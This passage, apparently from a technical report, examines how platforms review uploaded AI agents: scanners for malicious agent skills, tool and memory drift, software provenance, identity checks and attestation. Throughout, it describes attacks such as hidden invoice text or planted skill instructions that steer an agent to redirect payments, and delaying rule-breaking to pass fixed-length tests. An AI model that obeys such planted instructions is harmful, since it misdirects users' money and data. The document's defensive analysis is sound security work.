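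In an agent, the model computes as well as the code. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected an existing language model to a memory it could read and write. With suitable prompts and no change to the model, the combination could simulate a machine capable of running any program. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a model can do this without the added memory if it can generate text indefinitely. A very simple loop around a model can therefore, in principle, carry out any program that reaches the model as text. Real sessions end, so no agent has this unlimited power in practice, but an agent with simple code can still behave in complex ways.

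A restricted language does limit what the agent can do to the outside world. If the language has no command for contacting an unapproved address, no reply from the model can create one, provided that the software running the language has no flaws. The reviewer can rely on this limit without predicting how the agent will behave.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that proving a property of a fixed system does not generally show that the property will still hold after the system next modifies itself. A platform can require a new review after each change to an agent, but only if it controls every way the agent can change.

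### How often hard cases turn up

A platform might never receive a program that encodes Goldbach's conjecture. To measure how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Pérez-Acle then ran each one for a fixed number of steps to see whether it broke the rule.

Of the programs, 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test caught all the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. A 16-step test missed 2.9% of the longest unsafe programs, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs of any length, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Longer runs improved the confidentiality tests less. However long these tests ran, they wrongly flagged up to 0.37% of the compliant programs. The flagged programs published the same endless report at different speeds depending on the secret.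 Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical".

The experiment supports this only up to a point, because random strings of instructions don't resemble the agents people write. Pérez-Acle also left out programs whose true status the methods could not establish, and those may well include many of the hard cases.

Still, the objection largely holds for careless operators, because their mistakes are not designed to escape review and a decent test will catch many of them. It fails for malicious operators, who choose what to submit. They can get past any test of fixed length by making the program wait before it breaks the rule. If an operator knows that the platform tests each agent for an hour, they can make the agent wait for two. A platform that wants to guarantee something about every agent has to account for malicious operators too.

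### What the reviewer never sees

Even a reviewer who could predict exactly what the uploaded code would do with any input could not tell from the code whether the invoice agent would send the $1,840 to the supplier or to a fraudster. In outline, the code sends the invoice to the model, runs whichever tool the reply requests, and repeats. The recipient depends on the model's reply, and the zip file does not include the model.

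After the reviewer approves version 1, any of these events could change who gets paid without changing the code. The model provider could replace the model with a newer one. The invoice firm could rewrite the agent's instructions, which the code loads from a database when it starts. The company that runs the supplier-lookup tool could move it to another server. A client could upload an invoice with hidden text.

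Programmers call this kind of weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes it within a single agent run, where the agent checks something in one step and acts on it in a later one, and an attacker changes it in between. The invoice agent might look up a supplier's bank details just before someone edits the database. The gap between a platform's review and an agent's later sessions can last for months.

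Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, and many of those tools run on servers that belong to someone else. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a reviewer can read a locally installed tool and lock its version, whereas a remote tool can change at any time after approval. Security researchers call it a rug pull when an attacker wins approval for a harmless tool and then alters it. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, the software that connects to these tools does not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

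Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. In 370 cases the address had moved to a different host while the registered name stayed the same. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also does not record what each server's tools are supposed to do.

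Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for a shorter period, 89 days, and found that three quarters of the entries with enough observations never changed. About 12% changed within 30 days. Bharti's rates of change are lower partly because they include servers that published only one version. Both studies track only what the registry lists, but a tool can start behaving differently while its entry stays the same.

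Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured behavior directly in *ProbeID* by sending the same queries to 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to give different responses even though their version numbers had not changed. The sample is small, and a different response is not necessarily harmful, but the result shows that keeping the same version of a tool does not guarantee the same behavior.

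Chen and colleagues propose recording a tool's responses to a set of queries when the platform approves it, then repeating a secret selection of those queries later. This catches only changes that the repeated queries trigger. A supplier-lookup tool could return the right bank details for every supplier in the test and a fraudster's account for a supplier outside it. It could also answer every query correctly while sending copies of the queries to someone else.

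A platform can narrow the gap by freezing more of the agent. It could require operators to include their tools and instructions in the upload, and to use a model whose provider promises to keep a fixed version available. Statistical tests can check whether a provider is still serving the same model. Memory is harder to freeze, because an agent that keeps notes is supposed to change them. Anthropic warns that malicious instructions saved in an agent's memory can return every time the agent starts. For example, an invoice could cause an agent to save a false note that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent could then misdirect payments for months.

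Documents are even harder to review in advance. In an example from Anthropic, a tool that fetches files from GitHub can pass every malware check and still give the model a project description containing hidden instructions. Fixing software versions, verifying signatures and reading source code help against malicious software, but they miss this attack because the software is working as intended. Even if the platform froze every other part of the invoice agent, the agent would still have to read invoices that did not exist when the reviewer approved it.

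## What scanners catch and miss

A reviewer that sometimes fails can still be useful, so it matters how often real scanners catch real attacks. The best measurements come from agent skills. A skill is a folder containing a file of prose instructions for a task and sometimes scripts. When a task matches the skill's description, the agent reads and follows the instructions and runs the scripts with its user's permissions. A skill for the invoice agent might explain how to read Dutch invoices and include a script that checks tax numbers.

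Skills resemble uploaded agents in the ways that matter most for scanning. They mix code with prose instructions, they come from strangers, and a marketplace has to decide whether to list them. But skills are smaller, and many contain no scripts. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found scripts in 44.1% of the skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw assistant, and in 12% to 16% of those from three other sources. An agent always has code, and usually many libraries, so a scanner has more to misjudge. A malicious agent may also attack the platform, whereas a malicious skill attacks whoever installs it. The results below are therefore a better guide to what scanners are good and bad at than to their exact error rates on agents.

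### Four kinds of scanner

A signature scanner compares files with records of known malware. The best-known service, VirusTotal, passes each file to about seventy antivirus engines and checks the reputation of web addresses. It works well on files that somebody has already identified as malicious.

Without running the agent, static analysis searches its code and text for suspicious patterns, such as a password in the code or a command that downloads and starts a program. These patterns don't show whether the code's purpose is legitimate. For example, the invoice agent reads a secret key and sends it over the network whenever it pays a bill, and a program that steals keys does much the same.

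A test run executes the skill in a sandbox and records the files it opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. The tester can plant fake passwords and watch for anything that sends them out. The record covers only what happened during that run.

A language-model judge reads the instructions and code together and decides whether they fit the skill's stated purpose. This method is the closest to human review, and the judge can make the same mistakes as a human reviewer. Many products combine several of these methods.

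### The largest test with checked samples

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) tested nine scanners in twelve configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. Attackers had published 703 of the malicious skills, and 27 came from the scanners' own test suites. A language model produced the other 3,214 by adding known kinds of attack to harmless skills. An agent ran each generated skill in a sandbox, and Guo and colleagues kept it only if system records showed the planted behavior or a second language model judged that the attack had occurred. Two researchers checked 300 of the generated skills and agreed with every label. The benign skills were the most downloaded on ClawHub.

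Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags. A false positive is a benign skill that it flags.

| Scanner | Recall | False positives in 4,000 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with language model | 98.4% | 937 | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with language model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 620 | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | 84.0% | 2,542 | 63.6% |
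| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 384 | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 | 0.1% |

No scanner combined high recall with few false positives. The three with the highest recall all use a language model, and each flagged hundreds of popular, benign skills. SkillScan-Security, which uses fixed rules, reached 84.0% recall but also flagged almost two thirds of the benign skills. The tests used small, cheap language models, so larger ones might do better on both measures.

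VirusTotal's four false positives probably understate how often it flags benign skills. The benign skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which Holzbauer and colleagues report uses VirusTotal. For comparison, *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that VirusTotal had flagged 4.4% of the 41,743 skills that ClawHub's automated review rated clean.

Combining tools did not remove the trade-off. Guo and colleagues combined the best skill scanners with two older kinds of tool, one for finding malicious software packages and one for blocking prompt injection. When one alarm was enough to flag a skill, recall could reach 100%, but almost every benign skill was flagged too. When all three tools had to agree, the false-positive rate fell below 2% and recall fell to about 36%.

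### Why attacks in prose are harder to catch

A malicious skill can carry its attack in code, such as a script that sends private files to a stranger, or in prose, as an instruction for the agent to follow. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the code attacks and 74.8% of the instruction attacks, while Cisco's rules caught 46.9% and 18.7%. Sentry's full scanner caught 97.6% of the instruction attacks in Guo and colleagues' detailed results, although they write in their abstract that the strongest detector "collapses" on such attacks.

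Code that steals a file has to open the file and send it somewhere, and a rule or a test run can detect both steps. A harmful instruction may leave no evidence except its wording. Suppose a skill tells the invoice agent, "If an invoice shows new bank details, use them." A thief might write this to redirect payments, but a careless developer might write it to save time, so the scanner has to judge whether the instruction serves the skill's purpose. Scanners did worst on instructions that slip biased or false content into the agent's answers. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of these, and the language-model version of Cisco's scanner caught 32.1%.

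Filters for prompt injection don't solve this. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) explain in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* that such filters rely on a boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data. A skill consists of instructions from a third party, so a harmful command sits among many legitimate ones. Among the filters Guo and colleagues tried, one flagged all 3,944 malicious skills and all 4,000 benign ones.

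Part of the gap may come from how the attacks were labeled. System records confirmed most of the code attacks, but the evidence for instruction attacks was usually a language model's reading of the agent's output. An instruction attack counted as malicious even if the test agent noticed it and refused, so some of the attacks that scanners missed might have done no harm.

### Why the rankings change

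On the 703 skills that attackers had published, VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9%, overtaking AI-Infra-Guard's, which fell from 86.6% to 74.0%.

The published attacks were much alike. About 87% delivered malware, mostly by telling the user or agent to install a supposedly required program, and two accounts had published 81% of them. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials directly. AI-Infra-Guard's language model had little text to analyze, because many of these skills were just a short description and the name of a fake program. Guo and colleagues found many of the samples through public reports, so antivirus companies may already have had the malware on record. VirusTotal would probably do worse on a new campaign in its first days.

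In their own breakdown, Sentry's full scanner caught at least 92% of the published attacks, so they overstate the difference when they call the two rankings almost opposite.

A scanner's score depends heavily on the test. Cisco's rule-based scanner had a recall of 35.6% in MalSkillBench. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) reports 91% recall on 80 malicious skills, but the scanner also flagged 33 of 60 benign ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) reports 2.5% recall, with 1.1% of benign skills flagged. *The Devil Wears Markdown* counted any alert as a detection, regardless of severity. *MaliciousSkillBench* counted only alerts rated high or critical, and gave the scanner the instruction file without the rest of the folder. These choices probably explain much of the difference between the two results.

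Wang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the words in skills from several public collections. When tested on skills from the same collections, the best classifier flagged 9.4% of the benign ones. On skills from other collections, it still flagged 95.6% of the malicious ones, but also 62.4% of the benign ones, mainly because their style was unfamiliar. A platform that accepts new operators will often receive skills written in unfamiliar styles.

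### How often scanners agree

Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the marketplace Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, or 31%. Of these, 6,032 were flagged by a single scanner and only 33 by all five.

Koc and colleagues found the same pattern with three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills, where a single scanner accounted for 81.9% of the flagged skills. The scanners disagreed largely because they examine different things. ClawHub's review, done by a language model, rated 206 skills malicious. Of these, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that mainly analyzes instructions and permissions, had flagged 14. Of the 25,504 skills the review rated merely suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. No person checked these ratings, so they show how the tools differ but not which is right.

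In *Skill or Threat?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted scanners' findings by how each attack would work and found that about 80% of the mechanisms reported for a skill appeared in only one scanner's report. Some disagreement is only about names. In one case, two scanners flagged the same installation command, one as a supply-chain attack and the other as data theft. Gao and colleagues also warn against treating several clean reports as independent evidence of safety, since scanners that look for the same things can miss the same attacks.

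Most alarms seem to be false. Holzbauer and colleagues sampled skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had flagged, then had a language model compare each skill with the software project it came from. Of 2,887 cases, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two people then checked 18 of the flagged projects and judged them all harmless. This is good evidence that scanners raise too many alarms, but it does not show how many malicious skills the comparison would wrongly clear.

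### How many skills are malicious

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 98,380 skills from two public registries for malicious code. Pattern rules and a language model picked out 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran each one in a sandbox for up to 60 seconds with fake credentials, and 762 showed a warning sign. Two reviewers then read the code and logs and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the skills searched. Most of the 605 they did not confirm were legitimate tools with security-related functions, such as password managers. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

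The true number is higher. The researchers examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. At that rate, the full set would add about 78 malicious skills and raise the share to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that never activated during the test, and Liu and colleagues do not establish how many of these were harmful. If all were harmful, the share would be about 4%.

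Other counts vary with the marketplace and the date. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, or 1.9%. They work for Snyk, which sells a scanner, but they reviewed these cases by hand. Koc and colleagues cite an audit by the security firm Koi Research that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%, during an attack campaign. Etteib and colleagues scanned about 134,000 skills and confirmed 131, or 0.1%, though they reviewed only 359 by hand.

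### What an alarm is worth

When malicious skills are rare, even a modest false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. If *π* is the share of skills that are malicious, *r* the scanner's recall and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a marketplace scans 100,000 skills once each and 0.16% of them are malicious, as in the search by Liu and colleagues, so 160 are malicious and 99,840 are benign. Suppose also that scanners perform as they did in MalSkillBench, with AI-Infra-Guard as the example of a high-recall scanner and VirusTotal as the example of a cautious one.

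| | High-recall scanner | Cautious scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 86.6% | 21.6% |
| False-positive rate | 15.5% (620 in 4,000) | 0.1% (4 in 4,000) |
| True alarms | 139 | 35 |
| False alarms | 15,475 | 100 |
| Malicious skills missed | 21 | 125 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.9% | 26% |

The high-recall scanner raises about 111 false alarms for every true one. If a person needed ten minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take about 2,600 hours, compared with 23 hours for the cautious scanner. The high-recall scanner flagged 620 of the 4,000 benign skills, and it could have flagged no more than 5 for half of its alarms to be correct.

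Each assumption could be wrong. If 1.9% of skills were malicious, as in the Snyk count, about 10% of the high-recall scanner's alarms would be correct. If 12% were malicious, 43% of its alarms would be correct, so the scanner is much more useful during an attack campaign. The cautious scanner's figures depend heavily on the measurements used. With VirusTotal's 87.9% recall on published attacks, 58% of its alarms would be correct. With its original recall and the 4.4% false-positive rate from ClawHub, fewer than 1% would be. The calculation also assumes that ordinary skills trigger false alarms as often as the most popular ones do, and nobody has tested whether uploaded agents behave like either.

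Scanners make fewer errors when they have better evidence. Truong-Le and colleagues gave a language-model judge the records of a test run as well as the skill's content. It then wrongly flagged 5 of 60 benign skills, down from 21, and missed 17 of 80 malicious ones, down from 26. Adding static analysis results cut the misses to 12. If 0.16% of skills were malicious, this best version would still raise about 60 false alarms for every malicious skill it caught, although a sample of 60 benign skills gives only a rough estimate.

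### What scanning is good for

Scanning for known attacks takes little effort. One group, which reused the same templates, was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Once a reviewer confirms one such skill, a signature can find close copies across a marketplace in minutes. A platform can reasonably block these copies automatically.

A high-recall scanner is more useful for selecting skills for human review than for deciding which ones to admit. Etteib and colleagues set their detector to raise few alarms, and reviewers confirmed 131 of 359 flagged skills as malicious (36%), or 211 counting tools designed for attacking others. (The paper reports 83% precision, which does not follow from either count.) Even at 36%, reviewing flagged skills is a good use of time when perhaps one skill in several hundred is malicious. The project comparison that Holzbauer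 and colleagues used could shorten the review queue further. It cost about one cent per skill, so checking all 15,614 alarms in the example would cost about $150.

Scanning also helps careless operators. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found passwords or keys written into 34 ClawHub skills, some apparently by accident. A platform that finds a payment key in the invoice agent's code can warn the firm without blocking the upload. The firm's developers know whether the key belongs there, so they can dismiss a false alarm in a minute or two.

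A clean scan is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. In the example, about 1 skill in 625 is malicious before any scan. That falls to about 1 in 3,900 among skills that pass the high-recall scanner, but only to about 1 in 800 among those that pass the cautious one. These odds don't apply to an operator who has set out to pass the scan. If a platform gives agents wider access because they scanned clean, that operator can get wider access by passing the scan.

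## Provenance: knowing where an agent came from

Scanners examine what an upload contains. A platform can also check where the upload came from, which doesn't require recognizing an attack. Provenance is checkable evidence of who produced an artifact (any file that someone ships, such as a container image), what source it came from, and what build created it. A build is the process that turns source code and libraries into an artifact.

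Identity checks and provenance can give a platform evidence of who operates the invoice agent, who signed it, and which source and build produced it. They don't provide evidence that the agent is safe, because an agent that steals could have a known operator, a valid signature, and a documented source and build.

| Claim | Evidence | How the agent could still be harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A particular firm operates the agent | Company records, identity documents | The firm is a front for thieves |
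| The firm's account signed the agent | A digital signature | An intruder has taken over the account |
| A particular build service made the agent from a particular version of the code | A signed build statement | Someone put the theft into that code |

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) calls such records strong evidence of an artifact's identity and integrity, but warns against automatically treating them as proof that a system is safe.

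### Checking the invoice agent's image

Suppose the invoice firm now submits a container image instead of a zip file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open framework for recording and checking how developers build software. A platform that followed the verification advice in SLSA's *Build* specification, and added a component list and a fixed version, would take these steps:

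1. Compute the image's hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one byte of the image changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different image with the same hash.
2. Check the signature, which shows that someone with access to the firm's signing identity signed this exact image.
3. Read the signed build statement and confirm that it contains the same hash. The statement also names the build service, the source repository and the build settings.
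4. Compare the list of components, which gives the name and version of each library, with public records of known flaws.
5. Apply a policy. For this agent, the policy might accept only images that one trusted service built from the "main" branch of the firm's own repository. SLSA advises rejecting any build setting the policy does not recognize.
6. Record the hash and run only the image that matches it. A label such as "latest" could point to a different image tomorrow.
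7. Repeat the check for every update, compare the new build statement with the old one, and ask a person to approve any unexpected change.

The policy requires the platform to know what to expect. SLSA suggests that a platform could accept the first version and compare later ones with it, let the operator declare the expected values, or tie the agent's name permanently to one repository. Accepting the first version is easiest when the platform doesn't know the operator, but if an impostor submits that version, the platform will expect the impostor's repository from then on. None of these options stops a malicious operator, because the agent will always come from the operator's own repository and build service, as expected.

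### How signing and build statements work

In traditional signing, the firm keeps a long-lived secret key, and anyone who steals it can sign in the firm's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, replaces that key with a login. The firm's signing program creates a new secret key and a matching public key. It sends the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority with a token that identifies an email address, a service account or an automated build job. The authority checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to that identity. The program then signs the image and discards the secret key. A public log permanently stores the image's hash, the signature and the certificate.

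The platform checks that the signature matches the image, that the certificate names the expected identity, that Sigstore issued the certificate, and that the log contains the entry. The firm can also monitor the log for signatures it did not make. The log does not show how the image reached the platform. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), when a developer uploads the same signed artifact to two registries, both copies have identical signatures.

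Another project, in-toto, provides a standard format for claims about how an artifact was made. Its maintainers explain the format in a guest post for SLSA (2023). Each statement identifies an artifact by its hash, gives the type of claim, and makes the claim. One statement might record that a reviewer approved a change, another that the tests passed, and another which service built the result. The project's owner signs a "layout", a list of the required steps and the people or systems allowed to perform them. A checker compares the statements with the layout, so it can detect a skipped code review. However, because the layout comes from the project, a malicious operator can write one that requires no review.

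SLSA grades builds by how hard their records are to falsify. Its *Build* levels start at Level 0, which has no requirements. Level 1 requires a build record, but it is easy to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, which prevents people from altering the artifact unnoticed after the build. Level 3 also protects the build while it runs. Builds must not influence one another, and the developer's build steps must not be able to reach the secrets used to sign the record.

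### A harmful release with valid build records

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a project that makes JavaScript libraries. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) reports that the releases came out within a six-minute period and contained malware that stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and login keys. Each release had a valid signature and a valid build record.

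SLSA (2026) explains how the attackers did it. One of TanStack's jobs on GitHub's automated build service ran code from proposed changes with access to the repository's own resources. The attackers proposed a change containing malicious code, which put tampered files into a cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse. When TanStack's genuine release job loaded those files, the attackers' code took the job's identity token from memory and used it to sign and publish the malicious packages.

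The build records correctly named TanStack's repository, its release job and its main branch, so a platform that required all three would have accepted the packages. Some reports described the records as Level 3, but SLSA points out that npm, the registry that distributed the packages, provides only Level 2. A Level 3 build service would have blocked the poisoned cache. SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but isolation between builds is part of its definition of Level 3. SLSA also acknowledges that the misconfigured job that let the attackers in is outside the framework's scope.

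Provenance correctly identified the pipeline that the attackers had used, which investigators need to know, but it did not stop the release. According to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*, an outside researcher detected the attack within 20 to 26 minutes, and the maintainers marked the versions as unsafe within the hour. A platform that waited a day before accepting new library versions would have avoided them, though it would also have received urgent security fixes a day late. Both release jobs had also ended in failure, a warning sign that standard provenance tools do not check. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have caught the attack within minutes.

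A similar attack followed three weeks later. Unit 42 reports that an intruder used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious code to several of the company's repositories, bypassing code review. The normal pipeline then built at least 32 harmful packages with valid build records. Better build isolation would not have stopped this, because the source itself was malicious. SLSA's newer Source Track records whether a change went through the required review, and a policy requiring that evidence would have made the attack harder.

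Provenance does work against cruder attacks. AutoDoc Security Notes' *Last week I told you to check provenance* describes malicious versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript library, that attackers published by hand with a stolen token. These versions lacked the build records that genuine releases carry, so a platform that required those records would have rejected them.

A platform that builds agents for its operators also has to keep its own credentials out of reach of those builds, which Smithery failed to do.

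### Rebuilding the agent, and trusting the compiler

A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and settings gets exactly the same file. To make the invoice agent's build reproducible, the firm would have to use a fixed version of every library and remove details that vary between builds, such as the time of day. An independent party could then rebuild the agent on separate machines and compare hashes. SLSA notes that a clean rebuild of the TanStack packages would not have matched the poisoned ones. Rebuilding would not have revealed the Red Hat attack, because both builds would have included the malicious source.

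Two builds can also match because the same compromised tool produced both. A compiler is a program that turns source code into a form the machine can run. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a compiler could insert a backdoor that does not appear in any source code.

Thompson first changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that worked for every account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so Thompson added a second change that made the compiler recognize its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete both changes from the source. The compiler would still insert them into the new compiler whenever someone used it to compile the clean source.

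Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects against untrusted tools, and that an assembler or a processor's built-in instructions could hide malicious code just as a compiler can. The build tools therefore belong to the trusted computing base, because a build record can correctly identify the invoice firm's source even when the compiler has added something else.

Rebuilding is still useful despite this argument. David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation describes a countermeasure, diverse double-compiling. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a different, independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the builds should be reproducible but the final file differs from the suspect compiler, something is wrong. An attacker would have to compromise both compilers in compatible ways to escape notice. SLSA is also drafting a track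 for checking the components of the build platform. The platform still has to trust something under both approaches, but an attacker has to corrupt more of what it trusts.

### What an agent's build record leaves out

A valid build record for the invoice agent covers its loop and libraries, but not the hosted model, the instructions the agent loads at startup, or the remote supplier-lookup tool. The record also does not prove which image is running now; that requires attestation.

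Developers have begun to sign models. Google (2025) released a signing library with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI security firm HiddenLayer, so that users can check that an application's model is exactly the one its developers created. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) say in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the library supports models of any format and size. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalog. Signing helps operators who download a model and run it themselves, but the invoice firm calls a hosted model, so it never receives a file to check.

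Sharif proposes that providers sign each output along with information about which model produced it. One reason is that a provider could replace a model with a weaker one without telling customers. The proposal is one author's draft, not an adopted standard. Even if the provider signed the answer that led to the $1,840 payment, the signature would show where the answer came from but not whether the bank details were right.

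The two main formats for component lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have versions that cover models and datasets. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that would add instructions, initial memory and tool servers, but it has no working tools yet. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) generates a list of an agent's skills with each one's hash, declared permissions, dependencies and known flaws.

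A list made before the agent starts cannot show which parts it will use. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) therefore proposes a separate list for each run, which would distinguish the installed skills from those the agent used. Such a list could help the invoice firm explain a wrong payment, but it would still depend on the remote services to report their versions honestly. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* describes a tool that marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved, so that a reader can see which entries rest only on someone's claim.

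### What provenance is good for

When an agent causes harm, provenance helps the platform trace the harm to an account, a version of the code and a build. The invoice firm can then find out whether a payment to the wrong supplier came from last week's version or this week's, and who approved the change. An intruder may have used the account, so the trace gives investigators a place to start but doesn't necessarily show who is guilty.

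Component lists make recalls much faster. As *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains, they let someone who learns of a vulnerable component find every artifact that includes it. After the TanStack attack, a platform with accurate lists could have searched for the 84 bad versions and stopped each agent that contained one. An operator may omit components through carelessness or malice, so the platform should also generate its own list from the image where it can. A recall does not recover stolen credentials, so the operator still has to cancel and replace every key that a bad version could reach.

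Provenance also helps platforms exclude repeat offenders. Two accounts published most of the real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, so blocking a few accounts can remove many attacks. But blocking an account achieves little if its owner can quickly open another.

Some people will not attack if they expect to be identified. SLSA says Level 2 deters those who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs. Level 2 probably does much less to deter a thief who uses someone else's account or lives beyond the reach of the courts.

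### Identity checks and small operators

A platform can make banned operators less likely to return by requiring proof of legal identity. Google is now doing this for Android apps, and its *Android developer verification timeline* gives one aim as removing "the cover of anonymity from bad actors". It's FOSS's *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer* explains that a developer whom Google removes for distributing malware can otherwise come back under another name. The rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on September 30, 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Worldwide expansion begins in January 2027 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*).

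Google's original plan required Android developers to provide government identification, pay a fee and list every app they distribute, according to TechRepublic's *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree*. Android Authority reported that F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, objected that people should be free to run any program on a computer they own. That argument has little force against an agent platform, because operators run their programs on someone else's machines, next to other customers' programs.

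The privacy objection is stronger. Gadget Hacks points out that registration links a legal name to a piece of software, and that a court could demand the record, an intruder could leak it, or someone could share it with a hostile government. An operator whose harmless agent helps dissidents organize documents might reasonably refuse to register even if the fee were waived.

Google reports that registered apps account for nearly all installations from its own store and a large majority of those from elsewhere. This suggests developers of popular apps can meet the requirement. But the figures count installations, so they are weak evidence about small developers, and they do not show whether malware has declined. For developers who do not want to register fully, Google offers limited accounts that require no identity document, and it gives users a slower way to install unregistered apps.

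An agent platform could similarly match its identity checks to what an agent can do. It might let an anonymous operator run an agent that summarizes text, with no payment keys and few network connections. The operator could still prove that the same account signed each update. The invoice firm handles other people's money, so asking it for company records is reasonable, and a registered business already has them. The platform might also ask for a deposit, which would make replacing a banned account more expensive, but a large deposit would exclude some of the small operators that this arrangement is supposed to help.

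## Attestation and proof: verifying what runs

The build record for the invoice agent identifies an image, but the firm has only the platform's word that this image is the one running. Remote attestation provides better evidence, a report that the processor itself signs. With proof-carrying code, the operator submits a mathematical proof about what the agent can do, and the platform checks the proof before running the agent.

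### Attestation step by step

Attestation requires a protected environment, usually a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory, so the hypervisor and the host operating system cannot read it as they could read an ordinary virtual machine's. AMD, Intel and Arm all have designs for this. Suppose the invoice firm wants to run its agent in a confidential virtual machine, and to send the payment keys only after confirming that the right program is there. In outline, the exchange that Bodea and colleagues designed for Omega works like this:

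1. The processor measures the first software in the virtual machine, which means computing its hash. Each piece of software then measures the next one before starting it.
2. The firm sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The virtual machine creates a secret key and a matching public key. A security unit in the processor signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the public key.
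4. The firm checks that the signature traces back to the chipmaker, that the nonce is its own, and that the measurements match the values it expects.
5. The firm uses the public key to set up an encrypted channel to the virtual machine, and sends the payment keys through it.

The nonce stops the platform from reusing an old report made when the right software was running. The hash of the public key stops the platform from getting a genuine report from one machine and having the firm send its keys to another.

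The firm also needs to know what measurements to expect. It can compute the hash of its own image, but the virtual machine also contains firmware and an operating system that other people wrote, and every update to them changes the measurements. If those builds are reproducible, the firm or someone it trusts can rebuild the software and compute the hashes. Otherwise the firm has to accept the hashes from whoever made the software.

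### What the report leaves open

A valid report shows that specific code was loaded into a protected environment on a genuine processor, and that this environment has just answered the firm's challenge. It doesn't show that the code isn't malicious. If a thief writes an agent that copies bank details and publishes its hash as the expected value, the hash in the report will match.

Someone else may also have taken control of the program since it was measured. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) warns that attestation proves neither that an agent is honest nor that the measured software is still uncompromised. If the invoice agent reads the invoice with the hidden white text at 10:05, reports from 10:00 and 10:10 would show the same measurements, because the text changes what the model does without changing the program. An attacker who exploited a bug in the PDF library could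 likewise take over the running agent without changing the image. Omega assumes that a component keeps behaving as it did when it was validated, and does not try to defend against its later compromise.

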